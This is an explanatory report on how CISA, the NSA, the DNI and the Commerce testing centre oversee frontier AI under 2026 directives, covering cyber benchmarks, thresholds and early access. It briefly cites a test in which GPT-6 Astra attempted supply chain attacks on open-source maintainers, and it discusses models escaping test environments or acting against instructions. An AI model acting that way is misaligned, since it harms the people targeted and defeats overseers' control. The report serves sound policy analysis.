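# CISA, the NSA and the US intelligence community in the oversight of frontier AI

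## The agencies and how they came to oversee AI

In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave US cybersecurity and intelligence agencies a large role in overseeing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main agencies are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the office of the Director of National Intelligence (DNI). The DNI coordinates the intelligence community, which consists of the US agencies and offices that collect and analyse intelligence. None of these bodies was founded to oversee AI. They took on this role after one company's model proved, in the spring of 2026, to be extraordinarily good at finding ways to break into computers, and officials had to decide quickly who in government should test such models.

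### The agencies before 2026

Congress created CISA in 2018, inside the Department of Homeland Security, to defend the networks of civilian federal agencies and to advise the operators of critical infrastructure such as power plants, banks and hospitals. Its strongest power is the binding operational directive, an order that civilian federal agencies must obey. Private companies do not have to follow CISA's advice. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, lists two strands of AI work at CISA: a partnership with leading AI companies on cyber defence, and assessments of the risks that AI poses to infrastructure. Neither is a programme for measuring what a new model can do.

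The NSA, which President Truman set up in 1952, is older and much more secretive. It belongs to the Department of War, as the Defense Department is now called. It intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and secures the government's own classified and military networks, so it knows a good deal about both attack and defence. Its director also commands US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force. The NSA's AI Security Center works with companies and other agencies on protecting AI systems. Since late 2024 the center has also had orders to build classified tests of AI models, so the NSA already had something to build on in 2026.

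Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) in 2004, after the September 11 attacks, to make the separate intelligence agencies work together. The DNI's office sets priorities for what they collect and combines their analysis. When the agencies began working on AI, they mostly studied what foreign governments were building, what those governments might steal from American laboratories, and how they might disrupt the supply of chips.

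A civilian body within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement, has the longest record of testing commercial models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Joe Biden. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and in 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It kept testing models throughout these changes. It had agreements with the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It also chaired the TRAINS Taskforce, in which the NSA, CISA and the Energy Department's laboratories agreed to work together on tests. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*, the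 group dates from November 2024 and had members from more than ten agencies by May 2026. The agencies that later disagreed over who should test models were therefore already working together.

It was also a quarrel among bodies that do not regulate AI products. A regulator sets rules for companies and can punish those that break them. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) draws a contrast with the car industry, where the federal road-safety agency crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets standards that manufacturers have to meet. A security agency looks for threats, warns people about them and strengthens defences, while CAISI measures AI models. Any of these bodies ordinarily needs the developer's consent to examine an unreleased model.

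### Capability, security and behaviour

Officials and journalists often use "AI safety" and "AI security" interchangeably, which makes it hard to follow which agency does what. It helps to ask separately what a model can do, how well its owner protects it, and how it acts when people use it.

Capability is the most a model can do, for example whether it can find an unknown flaw in an operating system and write a program that exploits it. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), one of the two June directives, defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. This means that thieves should not be able to copy the model, saboteurs should not be able to alter it, and it should work when its users need it. Behaviour is what the model does and refuses to do in use. For example, it may or may not help a stranger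 who asks for a way into a hospital's network, and if it is given a routine office task and a set of passwords, it may or may not use the passwords for something else.

These properties vary independently, so evidence about one does not settle the others. A developer can guard a model very well and still find that it behaves badly. If a model breaks into a practice network with its safeguards switched off, the test shows that the model is capable of doing so, but not whether the version sold to the public would do it on request.

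The 2026 directives deal mainly with capability and security. The White House also addresses behaviour in NSPM-11, which requires that AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". This requirement covers systems that the military and the intelligence agencies adopt for their own use, and puts no duty on a company selling a chatbot to the public. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes the directives as part of a longer shift in federal policy away from AI safety, in the sense of aligning models with human values, and towards protecting AI from outside threats.

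### Policy under Biden

The older policy began with Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI safety that Biden signed in October 2023. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), also called NSM-25, lasted longer and set out a fairly careful division of labour for testing. The AI Safety Institute was to be the companies' main point of contact and to lead unclassified testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and models acting autonomously. The NSA's AI Security Center had 120 days to develop classified tests of how far a model could speed up offensive cyber operations. The Energy Department was to test for nuclear risks. Any agency that tested a model for safety had to share its results with the institute within 30 days, subject to secrecy rules. CISA was to help apply the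 institute's guidance to critical infrastructure.

Testing was voluntary for companies under this scheme too, and the NSA already had the classified part of the cyber work. The scheme was distinctive because it had a civilian body at its centre, which received everyone's findings. NSM-25 remained in force for Trump's first sixteen months back in office, until NSPM-11 replaced it. In its *Fact Sheet* on the change, the White House complained of "ideological mandates" and of dependence on single vendors. Neither complaint concerned testing, but the change also ended the civilian body's formal role in national security policy.

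### Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's makers, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human guidance. One flaw, in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, was 27 years old and allowed anyone who could connect to a machine to crash it. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. In the core of Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to let an ordinary user take complete control of the machine.

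Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology firms, the bank JPMorganChase and more than 40 other organisations so they could fix their systems before attackers had a comparable model. It said the model's hacking ability came from general skill at coding and reasoning. This was probably the most important detail in the announcement for a government, because every leading developer was working on coding skill. Other models would therefore reach the same point whether or not anyone intended it, and an arrangement with one cautious company would not be enough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which could also identify vulnerabilities quickly, came out within weeks.

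Access within the government was haphazard. In April, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the NSA revealed that the agency was using Mythos Preview, although its parent department had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" two months earlier and was trying to cut the company off. That dispute began when the Pentagon demanded the use of Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes and the company refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. CISA had no access at all. Anthropic had briefed the agency on the model, as a second report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on CISA, made clear, but the agency that advises banks and power plants could not try it, while some of the companies it advises could. CISA got in only in June. Even then, in the account of Defense One's *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (2026), the National Cyber Director's office, which coordinates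 cyber policy for the White House, had not settled how the agency should use the model. All three reports rest on unnamed officials and insiders, though they fit together well enough. (Mythos 5, a successor that Anthropic also restricted, is a different model.)

### The dispute over who should test

In early May the Commerce Department seemed to be ahead. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported new agreements for CAISI to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. Within days CAISI had taken its announcement off the web. *The AI Regulation Knife Fight* (2026), by the cybersecurity writer Tom Uren, explained the removal by citing Washington Post reporting that the White House was sensitive about the matter and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had proposed a rival testing centre in the DNI's office.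 The Post's sources described relations between Commerce and the national security aides as a "knife fight".

Hardly anyone argued that the intelligence agencies should stay out altogether, but people disagreed about who should lead. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) quoted Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, as saying it would be "insane" to deny the NSA early access to the best hacking tools. Himes also wanted a role for Commerce. Uren largely agreed, arguing that AI raises dangers well beyond hacking, such as help with biological weapons, where the NSA has no special knowledge. By the middle of the month, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* reported that the administration preferred to have the intelligence community lead.

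The order nearly failed. The White House invited the heads of the big AI companies to a signing on 21 May but called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their flights, according to Lawfare. Trump said he disliked parts of the text and worried about America's lead over China. The draft had provided for a government preview of up to 90 days before a model's release. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that the version Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days. It adds that the investor David Sacks, who had reportedly led the resistance, called the change "a game changer" because companies could now take part without delaying their releases. The preview was thus shortened to suit the companies' release schedules, and nobody involved is on record as having worked out how long a proper test takes.

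### The two directives

The first operative part of the White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defence. It directed CISA to issue directives and widen access to AI-based defensive tools within 30 days, and the Treasury to form a clearinghouse, with help from the NSA and CISA, to coordinate the finding and fixing of software flaws. The Treasury's prominence surprised many people, but its secretary, Scott Bessent, had taken up the danger to banks as soon as Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

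The other main part concerns the models themselves. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA were given 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capability. The NSA Director determines whether a model is above the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". The three agencies were also to design a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. These partners are organisations chosen to receive the model ahead of general release. Commerce, which had led the testing until then, kept a right to be consulted through NIST. Under a separate clause, none of this may be read as requiring a licence for new models.

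NSPM-11 followed on 5 June and deals mainly with the government as a user of AI. Its four "pillars" are adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. The military and intelligence agencies should take up frontier models quickly, fit commercial products to their needs, make sure the systems work and stay available, and keep human commanders answerable for their use. Under assurance, the White House also insisted that no company be able to disable or restrict a system on which the armed forces depend, a provision that recalls the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic. Beyond the government's own use of AI, the memorandum directs the AI Security Center to help willing companies protect their models from theft and the DNI to give priority to intelligence on foreign AI.

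Both documents are instructions from a president to the executive branch. They can tell an agency what to do with powers and money it already has. A statute, which Congress passes, can create new powers, fund them and bind private companies. The next president cannot cancel a statute by signing an order, which is how Trump cancelled EO 14110. Within two weeks, on 12 June, the Commerce Department made Anthropic suspend foreigners' access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Commerce could compel the company because it was using export-control powers that rest on statute. Under the voluntary framework it could only have asked. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) criticises the episode as unpredictable. Later in June the House Science Committee (2026) had a draft bill that would give NIST an AI centre by law, which would prevent an administration from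 renaming or emptying the centre at will.

The directives also changed what kind of evidence the government relies on. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek, outside researchers could look for mistakes in it. A classified test can use information that a published one can't, such as flaws still open to attack or knowledge of how foreign hackers work, but only people with a security clearance can check it. Within weeks of the order, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House about reports that it had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. ABC News found in November that the centre had stopped making its research public, had no permanent leader, was reporting informally to a White House office and had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. NIST has still published a draft guide to evaluation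 methods under the centre's new name, and is taking comments on it until February 2027. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, adds that the administration planned in October to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House.

The work now falls to the following agencies.

| Agency | Main job | Part in the oversight of frontier AI |
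|---|---|---|
| CISA | Defends civilian federal networks and advises critical infrastructure | Issues directives to civilian agencies, spreads defensive tools, helps develop the benchmark |
| NSA | Collects signals intelligence and secures classified and military networks | Decides which models count as covered; helps companies protect their models |
| Office of the DNI | Coordinates the intelligence community | Sets priorities for intelligence on foreign AI; the DNI also leads the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force announced in October 2026 |
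| CAISSI | Measures and tests AI models for the Commerce Department | Tests models by agreement with developers; NIST, its parent, advises on the benchmark and the framework |
| Treasury | Looks after the security of the financial system | Leads the clearinghouse; helps develop the benchmark and the framework |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Coordinates cyber policy for the White House | Advises the other agencies at nearly every step |

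## How the NSA decides which models count as covered

Section 3(a) of EO 14409 sets out in two sentences how a model becomes "covered". The government asks the developer of a covered model for up to 30 days of early access. Lawyers and policy analysts already disagree about what the section's second sentence means.

### What section 3(a) orders

The first sentence gave the Treasury, the Department of War (through the NSA) and Homeland Security (through CISA) until 1 August 2026 to build the classified benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, and to set the threshold. The second sentence gives "such a determination" to the NSA Director alone, with a different list of people to consult. The White House text divides the work like this:

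| Official | Building the benchmark and setting the threshold | Making the determination |
|---|---|---|
| NSA Director | Shares the lead | Decides |
| CISA Director | Shares the lead | Advises |
| Treasury Secretary | Shares the lead | No stated part |
| National Cyber Director | Advises | Advises |
| President's assistant for science and technology | Advises | Advises |
| NIST Director | Advises | No stated part |
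| Others at the Department of War | No separate part | Advise "as appropriate" |

NIST can therefore advise on the design of the test but has no stated part in applying it, though the NSA Director is free to consult it. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, also points out that an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body makes the final decision.

The disagreement is over what "such a determination" refers to. The nearest candidate is the instruction to "determine the threshold", which would mean that the NSA Director personally sets the threshold. *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*, by lawyers at the firm Wiley, says instead that the three departments set the threshold together and the Director only decides which models are above it. Wiley's reading fits the rest of the order better, since the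 first sentence already assigns the threshold to the departments. The difference may be small in practice if, as seems likely, the NSA does most of the technical work on the test.

The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", a phrase the White House did not define. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* gives the example of discovering or exploiting software vulnerabilities at scale. That is surely the core of the phrase's meaning, but it could also include codebreaking or staying hidden in a network for months.

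The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not require them to tell a company that its model is covered, or set a deadline for doing so. A developer can ask, because section 3(b) provides for companies to approach the government about models still under development. The NSA needs access to a model to test whether it is covered, but the early access in section 3(b) is for models that are already covered. For an unreleased model, the agency must presumably rely on the developer to provide it before that decision, or on the developer's own test results.

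### What developers know about the threshold

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted to know early whether models in development were likely to be covered. But three days after the announcement, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), much of the industry still did not know the thresholds or which models were on the list.

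People briefed on the White House meetings told Axios that a covered model is closed-source (open-weight models are exempt), has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September, one source described the working definition to Axios as the government telling industry, "you know when you're making a new frontier model, you know what I mean". In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models were covered among the things outsiders could not establish.

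The reported definition also differs in kind from the one in the order. A threshold of cyber capability depends only on what a model can do, whereas "state-of-the-art" is relative, so a model can lose that status when a competitor releases something better. If the threshold is fixed, nearly every new model will exceed it before long. If it moves with the leading models, officials could treat a model as dangerous in 2026 and ignore an equally capable successor in 2027. That might be sensible if defenders had used the year to repair their systems. The public evidence does not show which policy the government has chosen.

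It is also unclear how far the procedure was running by the end of the summer. Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, told a conference in late August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) pointed out that Kosiba did not establish that the programme was fully operating or that any company had handed over an unreleased model. By December, VandeHei (2026) had reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The article names no models and does not mention the benchmark, so these decisions may have rested on test scores, the judgement of a few officials, or both.

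### How public tests measure cyber capability

People without clearances cannot describe the NSA's tasks, but the agency has the same measurement problem as other testers, who have been working on it publicly.

The simplest test is an isolated challenge. The tester gives the model a program with a deliberate flaw and hides text that the model can reach only by exploiting the flaw. A computer can mark the answers, so testers can easily run many of these challenges. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the counterpart of the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a set graded by difficulty. Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6% of the harder tasks in the spring of 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did slightly better, though within the margin of error, while GPT-5.4 solved 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 solved 48.6%. The leading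 models have solved every basic task since at least February, so those tasks no longer distinguish them.

Developers can treat models with similar scores very differently. Sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) pointed out that GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, although OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 and Anthropic had held Mythos Preview back. A government threshold based on those benchmarks would have covered both models or neither, which is a fair argument for having one.

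In ExploitBench, the tester supplies a vulnerability and the model has to develop a complete working exploit for it, which is more than a typical isolated challenge requires. The American and British centres published results from this test, with error bars, in July 2026 in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, appeared seven weeks after the order, so the American centre was still publishing some of its cyber work then.

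Another method is to test a model on real software, which is closer to what worries governments but harder to score. Nobody knows how many undiscovered flaws a web browser contains, so a tester cannot calculate what share the model found. Somebody also has to confirm each discovery. OpenAI's experts tested GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September, in this way. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Astra found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in an operating system assessment and produced a working exploit against a hardened system within 12 hours. OpenAI reported the flaws but withheld the names of the products because some users may not have installed the fixes.

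The security lab Irregular tested the same model on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges. Astra solved 86 of them (38%), compared with 34 (15%) for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its successes included attacks on browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. Neither model solved any of the seven challenges in the top tier. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) concludes that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Irregular also scored evasion, the skill of escaping detection, and found that Astra was hardly better at it than Sol (52% compared with 51%), which a single overall score would have hidden.

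Real intruders have to carry out many steps in sequence, and a model that is good at each step may still fail to complete the whole attack. Testers therefore build cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with many machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" has 32 steps and about 20 machines spread over four subnetworks, and the model starts with no passwords. Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in April. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer version also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range that no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

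That last result shows why classifying a model can be difficult. Mythos Preview kept its name while its abilities grew, so a determination based on the earlier version would have been out of date. In August, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they meant to release. That helps, although developers can also improve a model after release.

The newest public result, dated 1 December, is for Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far. Zero Energy has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, got through the network on all their completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results measure what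 the models can do, not what the commercial versions would do on request.

These tests of GPT-6 Astra seem to contradict each other, probably because each tester meant something different by a well-defended target. Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, OpenAI's experts saw one on a hardened system, and AISI saw the model get through its best-defended network every time. If the NSA's threshold were "can break into a hardened system", Astra would meet it on OpenAI's and AISI's tests but not on Irregular's.

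### Why a threshold needs a budget

Even with the tasks fixed, a score depends on how many tries the model gets. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose a model succeeds on 5% of single attempts at some task. It fails a given attempt with probability 0.95, and if the attempts are independent it fails all of 50 attempts with probability 0.95^50, which is about 0.08. The chance that it succeeds at least once is then

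1 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.92, or 92%.

With 10 attempts, the chance is about 40%. If the government set the threshold at a 50% chance of success, the same model would be far below it with one attempt and above it with 14 or more. So calling a model "above the threshold" means very little unless the tester also states how many attempts the model had.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, and real attempts rarely are. A 5% success rate might mean that the model has a small chance at every task in the set, or that it always solves one task in twenty and never solves the others. In the second case, 50 attempts at each task achieve no more than one. A tester has to repeat each task several times to find out which is true. Repeated attempts can also expose an attacker, because a clumsy attempt on a live network may alert the defenders, though someone studying their own copy of a program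 can fail repeatedly without anyone noticing.

In AISI's results for The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The gap is much smaller if each model has five independent attempts, because at those rates their chances of at least one success are about 83% and 99%. Ten attempts is also a small sample, and three successes are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

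Results also depend on how long each attempt can run. Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and testers usually cap the number a model may use. AISI plots the steps that models complete on The Last Ones against the tokens they use. It also estimates a "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's February 2026 estimate that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months, at 80% reliability and with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Three months earlier, the estimate had been 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend too. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows nearly sixfold in a year, so a threshold that only one model could reach in June might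 exclude hardly any new model by the following summer. The order requires the departments to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, and at this pace they will have to update it often.

A model that can run code, search documentation and keep notes will also usually beat the same model without those tools. A usable threshold would therefore have to specify the tools as well as the number and length of attempts, for example that the model succeeds on at least half the tasks, within 50 attempts of 2.5 million tokens each, with standard security tools and no human help. The right limits depend on the attacker. A foreign intelligence service can afford thousands of attempts while a lone criminal can afford only a few, but as computing gets cheaper the criminal will catch up, even if the model does not change. The NSA may have settled all this carefully, but if so, the developers who have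 talked to reporters do not seem to know about it.

### Capability thresholds and compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", and it imposes extra duties. Biden's EO 14110 had used a compute threshold ten times higher to decide which developers had to report to the government.

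A developer can check this kind of threshold with simple arithmetic. By a common rule of thumb, training compute is about six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal values) multiplied by the number of training tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters reaches 10^25 operations after about 8.3 trillion tokens. The developer knows this before training starts, and the regulator can verify it from records, without anyone needing a security clearance. European law also requires the developer to notify the authorities and lets it argue that its model is not dangerous despite crossing the threshold. Section 3(a) contains no such procedure.

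The weakness of using compute is that it measures the resources that went into a model rather than the capabilities the government wants to know about. Developers learn to get more capability from the same compute. A model trained mostly on biology and one trained mostly on code can have the same total compute and very different hacking skills. The newer Mythos Preview beat a cyber range that the earlier version could not, probably without a proportionate increase in compute. If the government needs to decide which models can break into a bank, a direct test of capability is the better measure.

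Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests that officials keep their tests classified but publish a computing or capability screen, updated over time, so developers could tell whether they were under review. Publishing the screen would also spare companies the guessing that Axios' sources described. The NSA would give up hardly any secrecy, since "we test every model trained with more than so many operations" reveals none of the test questions.

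### What the NSA's expertise and secrecy add

The NSA knows from its own operations which parts of a break-in are difficult in practice. When its testers build a simulated network, they can use real cases to decide how alert the defenders should be and how long an intruder must stay hidden, while public testers have to guess. NSA testers can also use flaws that are not yet publicly known, which nobody could responsibly put in a published benchmark.

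The NSA's advantage is clearest in codebreaking. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing centre in 2026 that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had independently found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet, but said there was no immediate threat. None of the public tests described above was designed to measure this ability, whereas the NSA employs people who can judge such results the day they arrive.

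VandeHei goes further and calls the NSA the only federal agency with the technical skill and staff to test the top models by attacking them. That is too strong. As Lawfare noted in May, the Commerce Department's centre had a head start in building the expertise and infrastructure for testing. It would be more accurate to say that the NSA knows more than the centre about hacking and cryptography but less about testing models.

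Apart from guarding against espionage, secrecy helps keep test scores accurate. Developers train models on text from the internet. If a tester publishes a challenge, someone will post the solution, and the next model may be trained on it, so its score would measure memory. A secret test avoids this. It also prevents a company from training its model specifically to pass, or to score just below the threshold if the company doesn't want the model classified as covered.

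A test can be kept secret without being classified. AISI can withhold its test material and still publish scores, and it built its harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, part of Britain's signals intelligence agency. Classification also does not guarantee secrecy. Defense One explained that "access" could mean that the NSA uses a model through a service the company controls, or that it runs a copy inside a government environment. If the NSA uses the company's service, the test questions pass through the company's computers, and the NSA has to trust the company not to keep them.

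One contributor to the reactions collected by IAPS, a think tank on AI policy, called the classified benchmarks and the process for identifying covered models important steps towards a more systematic approach. Before June there was no agreed procedure, as CISA's long wait for Mythos Preview showed, so even a basic one would be an improvement.

### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and decides who meets it, with no outside check for mistakes. On Wiley's reading, this overstates the case, because CISA and the Treasury help set the threshold. The NSA also already sets and applies standards for the encryption equipment that protects classified information, without much complaint. But the government buys that equipment and can be as strict as it likes about it, whereas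 AI companies mean to sell their models to other people. A second opinion on those models seems worth having, since even competent testers disagreed about GPT-6 Astra.

The federation proposes that the Department of War appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These research institutions work for the government under long-term agreements that restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess. The candidates are MITRE's national security centre, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do in FedRAMP, the programme through which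 the government approves cloud services. The federation concedes that adding an assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the contracts and facilities already exist.

This proposal is practical and probably the best available for a test that has to stay classified, but it solves only part of the problem. The centres are independent of the developers but much less independent of the government, and the federation counts their working relationships with the benchmarking agencies as an advantage. The NSA itself sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre. An assessor of that kind could catch a badly designed task or an arithmetical error, but it might not tell its main client that the threshold was in the wrong place. Of the four centres, the Software Engineering Institute or Lincoln Laboratory would look more credible as an assessor.

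Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a group that favours light regulation of technology, presented the developers' side of the complaint in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. He argued that the label is not voluntary, because the NSA applies it using a test that a company cannot see or contest: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label." The text of the order supports this argument, since it provides no appeal and, under section 5(c), a standard clause in executive orders, creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court.

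Koopman's argument is strongest for models that are already on sale, since the NSA can buy access like anyone else. For an unreleased model, the agency needs the developer's help, and if the company refuses, the NSA has nothing to test until launch day, when it is too late for early access. The label itself imposes no legal duty, so on paper a mistaken label leads only to an unwanted request. But if VandeHei is right that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, a mistaken label can delay a product. A company in that position has a good claim to know at least its model's score, the number of attempts allowed and the threshold the model crossed. The agencies could give a cleared employee all of that without revealing any of the test tasks.

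### Risks outside the benchmark

A model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would not reach the threshold in section 3(a), because skill in biology does not count towards it. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* compares the order with the risk categories in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which include biological and chemical attacks carried out with AI's help and the loss of human control over AI, as well as cyberattacks. The order addresses cyberattacks, the danger that Mythos Preview had made obvious.

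A narrow test has some merit, because a benchmark meant to measure every danger would probably measure most of them badly, and other agencies can test for biological or nuclear risks. But section 3 provides no other way for a model to be covered, so a dangerous result in biology would not make it covered. The framework's reported wording, "national security risks", is broad enough to include biology, but nobody has defined it, so a developer with a worrying result from its own laboratory cannot tell whether the framework applies.

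Loss of control is a harder case because it overlaps with hacking. A model that can get through a defended network could do more damage if it acted against its instructions, and could more easily escape its developer's test environment. A high score on the NSA's benchmark is therefore some evidence of how bad such an event might be. Its likelihood depends on how the model behaves when nobody has asked it to attack anything, which testers cannot observe when they instruct it to break into a network.

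## Early access to models and the secrecy of results

The voluntary framework, which the White House finished in time for its August 2026 deadline, sets out how a developer can give the government access to an unreleased model. Officials have shown the text only to the companies involved, so outsiders know about it mostly from the order and from people who attended the briefings.

### From first contact to trusted partners

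The process begins when a developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins tells developers of models with strong hacking capabilities to expect this conversation. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days. The developer and the government also jointly choose the trusted partners who will get the model next.

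In the White House text, the 30 days come before the date a developer plans to give the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. Press reports often describe them as coming before the model's release. A developer might give the NSA access on 1 March, send the model to banks and software companies on 31 March and start selling it in May. The order does not specify how long the partners can have the model before the public does. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer could offer the agencies five days and still be within the wording.

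The Congressional Research Service warns that the review may be too short to identify some risks. The assessment of Kimi K3 gives a rough idea of what testers can do in the time. Moonshot AI, the model's Chinese developer, released it on 16 July, and NIST published the preliminary American and British results on 23 July, so a week was enough to run a small set of established tests. A month should be plenty for such tests, but it may not be enough to confirm the flaws a model finds in real software or to notice rare bad behaviour.

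The order gives two aims for choosing partners, promoting secure innovation and strengthening the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but it does not define "trusted partner". According to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), it was unclear in August who would qualify and whether foreign governments could. A partner gets time to repair its own systems and a commercial head start in building products with the model. Adding partners gets more software repaired early but also increases the number of people who could leak or misuse the model.

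### Protecting the developer's secrets

A company that lends an unreleased model to the government is trusting officials with its most valuable property. The order therefore makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk (such as theft by employees), intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The limit on use may matter most to a company dealing with the NSA, which uses hacking tools as well as testing them, because the company would want to know that a model lent for evaluation will not be used in an operation abroad.

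The order leaves the details to the framework. People briefed on it told Axios that the models would sit in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who used them, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to suggest that the company's own staff would lose some access during the review. That would be significant, because companies use their unreleased models internally in ways outsiders know little about. But the phrase could just as well refer to government employees, which would fit better with the logs and the secure storage. The Congressional Research Service says that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

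### If the developer declines or the tests find danger

The order sets no penalty for a developer that declines and no procedure for handling a dangerous result. It does not let the agencies extend the 30 days, for example, or require the developer to delay the release, and a separate clause rules out reading it as a licensing scheme. Two cases from June 2026, before the framework existed, give a better idea of what the government might do.

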